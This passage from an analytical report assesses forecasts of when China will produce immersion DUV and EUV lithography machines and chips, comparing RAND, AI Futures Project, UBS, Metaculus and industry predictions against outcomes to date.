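Both speeds are about half those of ASML's leading models at the time. Prototypes and machines for research or demonstration did not count. But neither question limited overlay error or required Chinese parts, so a machine that had a German lens and was too inaccurate for 7 nm chips could have met the terms. The questions therefore covered much less than RAND wanted to know. Ying Yi Dang, the RAND fellow who helped to write them, told the RAND Forecasting Initiative that "indigenization" means being able to make the equipment for all the advanced chips China needs for AI.

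Forecasting closed on 30 November 2024, 13 months before the first deadline. When that deadline passed, the only Chinese immersion machine known to be in a fab was Yuliangsheng's, which SMIC was still testing, so the answer was almost certainly no. A common way to score a forecast is

score = (probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and saying 50% always scores 0.25. The crowd's 37% scores 0.14. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2024) shows the crowd at 25% in early November, which would have scored 0.06. The crowd became more optimistic in the last few weeks and so got further from the right answer. RAND had also told participants that it would not score them, which may have made them less careful.

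RAND also consulted experts using the Delphi method, in which panel members give estimates, hear one another's reasons and revise. RAND's *How to Forecast China’s Lithography Leap* compares the two approaches. According to ThinkTankWeekly's 2026 summary of the study, published under the same title, the panel was slightly more accurate and put more emphasis on how little time China had. Both groups identified similar factors.

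The panel's win is weak evidence that expert panels forecast better than crowds. Only one of the two deadlines has passed, so the comparison rests on one event. When an event does not happen, the group that gave it the lower probability scores better, even if its members were just more pessimistic by habit.

The crowd's 45% forecast for Chinese EUV before 2030 looks too high. ASML took 9 to 11 years to go from its demonstration tools (2006 to 2008) to its first high-volume machine in 2017. At the same pace, China would go from its 2025 Shenzhen prototype to a high-volume machine between 2034 and 2036. To get there before 2030, it would have to move about twice as fast as ASML did.

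### The results so far

| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET's experts, 2021 | Internationally competitive Chinese lithography | Various dates | No agreed test | Unresolved |
| Research firms, July 2023 | Huawei 5G phone with an SMIC chip | Soon, at yields below 50% | On sale in August 2023 | None |
| Industry association and BCG, May 2024 | China's share of world capacity below 10 nm in 2032 | 2% | Already 2% to 5% | Probably too low |
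| RAND's crowd, November 2024 | Immersion machine at 140 wafers an hour before 2026 | 37% | None known | Too fast |
| RAND's crowd, November 2024 | EUV machine at 90 wafers an hour before 2030 | 45% | Prototype only | Unresolved |
| ASML's chief executive, 2024 | China's lag in chipmaking | 10 to 15 years | 5 years for chips, at least 17 for machines | Depends on the measure |
| ASML's chief executive, April 2025 | Chinese EUV technology | "Many, many years" | Prototype already built, no chips | Too slow for a prototype, unresolved for production |
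| US Commerce Department, June 2025 | AI chips Huawei could make in 2025 | At most 200,000 | About 805,000 shipped | Too low for supply, unknown for SMIC's own dies |

Several of these outcomes are estimates. Huawei does not publish its chip shipments and SMIC does not publish its advanced capacity, so better data could change the result in at least two rows.

### The AI Futures Project's calculation

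In the most detailed public forecast, from June 2026, AI Futures Project used ASML's history to estimate when China will reach two milestones. The first is large-scale commercial production of 7 nm chips with Chinese immersion machines, and the second is the same for chips at 5 nm or below with Chinese EUV machines. A working machine alone would not meet either milestone.

Both of its methods use the same sum:

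forecast = date of a Chinese milestone + years others took from the equivalent point to volume production

The industry method takes the time the world's chip industry needed to develop a technology and adds it to the date China's effort began. For immersion, the industry needed 30 years, from Nikon's first DUV research machine in 1988 to TSMC's 7 nm production in 2018. Adding 30 years to SMEE's founding in 2002 gives 2032. Counting instead from the first KrF machines, which ASML shipped in 1991 and SMEE in 2011, gives 2038. For EUV, the industry needed 23 years, from Intel's consortium in 1997 to TSMC's 5 nm chips in 2020. China's EUV effort could have started in 2015, with Made in China 2025, or in 2021, when Huawei turned to equipment after losing access to TSMC.

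The product method is to find the ASML machine that most resembles the best Chinese one. AI Futures Project matches Yuliangsheng's prototype to ASML's machines from 2007, and the Shenzhen prototype to the EUV demonstration tools from 2006 or 2008.

| Milestone | Method | Earliest | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion, 7 nm | Industry | 2002 + (2018 − 1988) = 2032 | 2011 + (2018 − 1991) = 2038 |
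| Immersion, 7 nm | Product | 2025 + (2015 − 2007) = 2033 | 2025 + (2018 − 2007) = 2036 |
| EUV, 5 nm | Industry | 2015 + (2020 − 1997) = 2038 | 2021 + (2020 − 1997) = 2044 |
| EUV, 5 nm | Product | 2025 + (2020 − 2008) = 2037 | 2025 + (2020 − 2006) = 2039 |

AI Futures Project takes the midpoint of each range, which puts immersion lithography at about 2035 with either method and EUV at 2038 or 2041, depending on the method. It treats these dates as starting points to adjust, and argues that anyone who expects either milestone in the 2020s needs strong reasons.

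The 2033 date does not quite fit the stated milestone, because it counts to 2015, when ASML released a machine suitable for 7 nm, and TSMC did not sell 7 nm chips until three years later. Of the dates this method produces, only 2036 fits the definition. The result also depends heavily on which ASML machine is treated as the equivalent of Yuliangsheng's. The Financial Times compared Yuliangsheng's machine to the NXT:1950i, which ASML shipped in 2009. Counting from that year gives 2034, while counting from 2004, when ASML made its first immersion machine, gives 2039.

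### One company's history

The ranges reflect uncertainty about which dates to pair. They are not margins of error in the usual sense, because we can't tell from a single history how much longer or shorter the same work might have taken with different luck. Nikon is a second example for immersion, but AI Futures Project excludes it because ASML has nearly the whole market.

ASML is also the only company that finished an EUV machine fit for production. Canon and Nikon gave up. A forecast based only on ASML estimates how long a successful programme takes but omits the chance of failure, so the true odds of Chinese EUV by 2044 must be lower than the calculated odds. SMEE also had less to build on than ASML, which Philips had spun out of an existing research effort. But China can avoid the technical dead ends that delayed ASML.

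It is possible to test the industry method on milestones that China has already passed. ASML shipped its first immersion machine in 2004. Using the same starting dates, the method would have predicted the first Chinese one for

2002 + (2004 − 1988) = 2018 or 2011 + (2004 − 1991) = 2024

SMIC was testing one in 2025, later than both. For an EUV machine comparable to ASML's demonstration tools of 2006, the sums are

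2015 + (2006 − 1997) = 2024 or 2021 + (2006 − 1997) = 2030

and the Shenzhen team finished in early 2025, near the early end. The method was too optimistic in the first case and about right or too pessimistic in the second. Two cases are very few, but they give no sign that ASML's history is always too slow a guide. Both are also first machines, for which foreign parts help most, so they may not tell us much about the later work on reliability.

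AI Futures Project lists other reasons to move the dates earlier or later. Chinese hackers have broken into ASML several times and could steal designs. But controls on etching, deposition and measuring machines could leave China without a fab advanced enough to test an EUV scanner properly.

### Does the July 2026 news contradict the forecast?

A month after this forecast appeared, The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, a Reuters story, reported that China had begun "mass producing" immersion machines. The news concerned Aishengna's first few machines, which DIGITIMES described as 28 nm machines entering validation in fabs. Because the forecast was for 7 nm chips in volume, the news doesn't show that China is at least six years ahead of schedule.

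AI Futures Project had allowed for such news. It cited Yuliangsheng's plan to start mass production in 2027 and expected the company's machine to resemble the NXT:1950i. If Aishengna's 2026 machines are as good as the NXT:1950i, progress at ASML's pace would lead to 7 nm volume production nine years later, in 2035. The news is stronger evidence against sceptics who expected SMEE's failures to continue than against AI Futures Project's forecast.

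Press coverage also blurred the forecast. The headline of *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026) gives 2038 for the first viable Chinese scanner capable of 7 nm. That matches the end of the AI Futures Project's range of 2032 to 2038, but the range is for large-scale use, which should come some years after a first viable scanner.

The forecast will prove too slow if SMIC sells large numbers of 7 nm chips made on Chinese scanners before 2032. More machine deliveries alone would not show this.

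### UBS, Dylan Patel and the forecasting sites

| Forecaster | Date | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users | September 2025 | 80% that a fab uses a Chinese machine in volume production before 2028 | 80% that a Chinese firm markets a machine before 2033 |
| Dylan Patel | March 2026 | Fully domestic by 2030 | "Pre-commercial" by 2030 |
| Ahn Jin-ho | April 2026 | | Volume production unlikely before 2036 |
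| AI Futures Project | June 2026 | 7 nm chips at scale, 2032 to 2038 | 5 nm chips at scale, 2037 to 2044 |
| UBS | September 2026 | High-volume manufacturing, 2028 to 2031 | No viable machine before 2036 |

UBS expected China to have its own immersion machines in two to five years and ruled out a viable EUV machine within ten. TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade* reports the ten years correctly in its text, but "this decade" in the headline would end in 2030. The Star's *China’s EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026) has the same problem. The Korean researcher Ahn told its reporter that China might demonstrate an EUV machine once but was unlikely to have one for volume manufacturing "within the next decade". Both headlines shorten the forecast period by about six years.

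UBS's analysts concluded from patents for light sources and lasers that China is about where ASML was in 2004, according to TrendForce. At ASML's pace, China would reach 7 nm immersion production in 2040 and EUV production in about 2041, which is in the middle of AI Futures Project's range. UBS gives a much earlier date for immersion, so it must be referring to simpler chips or assuming that China will move several times as fast as ASML did. Laser patents are also weak evidence of progress on mirrors, which seem to be the worst problem in Shenzhen.

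Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV tools and pre-commercial EUV tools by 2030. The EUV prediction is almost certain to hold, since one could already call the Shenzhen prototype pre-commercial. The DUV prediction is bolder than it looks, because it would require a Chinese lens and laser good enough for production within four years, and today's machines reportedly use German lenses and Japanese parts.

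The most optimistic forecasts come from Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast. The 80% for EUV comes from 38 people who answered *Will a Chinese firm market an EUV photolithography machine before 2033?* (DerMannOhneEigenschaften, 2023). Metaculus users also gave a 90% chance that a Chinese fab will have a volume production process with EUV by then. This is odd, because the second event sounds harder than the first. Slightly different groups of people probably answered the two questions, though forecasters may instead expect a fab to use a machine that nobody openly sells, or think the Dutch government will let ASML export again. If the machine has to be Chinese, China would need to do in eight years what took ASML 12 to 14, which means working at least one and a half times as fast.

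Another Metaculus question, *When will China manufacture extreme ultraviolet lithography equipment domestically?* (2023), requires only a "fully functional" EUV machine. AI Futures Project objects that one prototype might be enough, many years before a commercial model. The median forecast was November 2027 in August 2025, with a quarter of the probability before mid-September of that year. Within weeks the median moved to June 2027, but this shift means little with so few forecasters. Only one more person had joined the 27 already forecasting.

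### Could AI make the old timetables too slow?

ASML developed its EUV machines without modern AI systems. Chinese engineers can use AI to write code. AI Futures Project also expects better simulations, which would replace some physical tests, and later perhaps automated laboratories that run experiments faster. Engineers could also use AI to search data from scanners in use for the causes of rare faults.

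How much time this saves depends mainly on the share of the work AI can speed up. If that share is s and AI makes it k times as fast, then

new time = old time × (1 − s + s ÷ k)

If AI makes 30% of the work three times as fast, the total time falls to 80% of the original. The product method's estimate of 12 to 14 years for EUV then becomes 10 to 11, and the forecast moves from 2037–2039 to about 2035–2036. If AI makes half the work five times as fast, the total time falls to 60% and the forecast moves to 2032–2033. Even if the 30% in the first scenario took no time, EUV would arrive in 2033 at the earliest. These shares are guesses, and automated laboratories could raise them a lot.

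Evidence from 2026 suggests that physical work still limits the speed of progress. ASML has demonstrated a 1,000 W light source but does not expect its machines to benefit until about 2030, even though it can use the same kinds of AI tools and knows EUV better than anyone. Late deliveries from Chinese suppliers delayed the new immersion machines. In Japan, cleanroom contamination delayed Rapidus. Better software might have helped in each case, but people still had to polish the parts, clean the room and run the machine for months.

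However, AI also makes success more valuable. ASML's first EUV customers mainly wanted the machines to make phone chips and bought tens of them a year, while AI Futures Project thinks Chinese chipmakers could want more than 100 a year to make AI chips. That gives the government a reason to pay for several teams and spare machines, so engineers can run more tests at once. Together with better AI, this is a good argument for the early end of the ranges or somewhat before it, but a much weaker one for EUV production by 2030, because the endurance tests alone would take up much of the remaining time.

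### Is there a pattern in the errors?

The record only partly fits a plausible rule, that outsiders expect first demonstrations too late, and volume production and independence from foreign parts too soon. The Mate 60 chip and the EUV prototype seem to fit. But officials' forecasts of Huawei's AI chip volume were too low, and China's first immersion machine in a fab came later than SMEE and the government had promised.

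It works better to separate chips made on imported machines from the machines that Chinese firms build themselves:

| | China did better than forecast | China did worse than forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Chips made on imported machines | SMIC at 7 nm, Huawei's AI chip shipments in 2025, N+3 for AI chips | CXMT's HBM, perhaps SMIC's capacity in 2025 |
| Chinese-built lithography machines | EUV prototype | 2015 targets for DUV, SMEE's delivery dates, RAND's immersion question |

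The N+3 entry refers to TechInsights' March 2026 judgement that the process was not viable for data-centre chips, and the HBM entry refers to the premature 2024 report about CXMT.

The imported machines explain much of the difference. A fab with good scanners can make finer features by accepting lower yields and higher costs, and outsiders seem to have underestimated how much of both China would accept. A firm that builds its own scanner cannot make up for a poor lens this way. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* calls lithography the most stubborn of China's bottlenecks and puts SMEE's share of the world market at 4% even for i-line machines, which are among the simplest.

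Many of the forecasters also had an interest in the outcome. The optimistic dates for Chinese machines came largely from officials and companies that wanted funding. The low estimates came from an American official defending export controls, a lobby for American chipmakers, and the head of ASML. In The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims*, Ahn illustrated how announcements can mislead with the example of Esol, a South Korean firm that develops EUV sources for inspection machines. He said one could truthfully claim that Esol had invented a new light source and printed a pattern, but that this would mean little for making chips commercially.

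This section relies on about a dozen forecasts, which are not a random sample. People remember the officials whom the Mate 60 proved wrong, but forget the research firms that predicted it and nearly every correct forecast that nothing would happen. For example, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *In 2022, will the Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment Co. list a new* (2022) records a final forecast of 3%, from 60 people, that SMEE would add a new lithography machine to its website that year. SMEE added none, so the forecast scores 0.0009, far better than any other here, though the question was also much easier.

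The forecasters' overall record is probably better than its reputation, because successes of this kind are forgotten. A fair test would need a list of questions with fixed terms, chosen before anyone knew the answers. RAND's site came closest, but it has shut down, and the forecasts on its EUV question will be five years old by the question's deadline.
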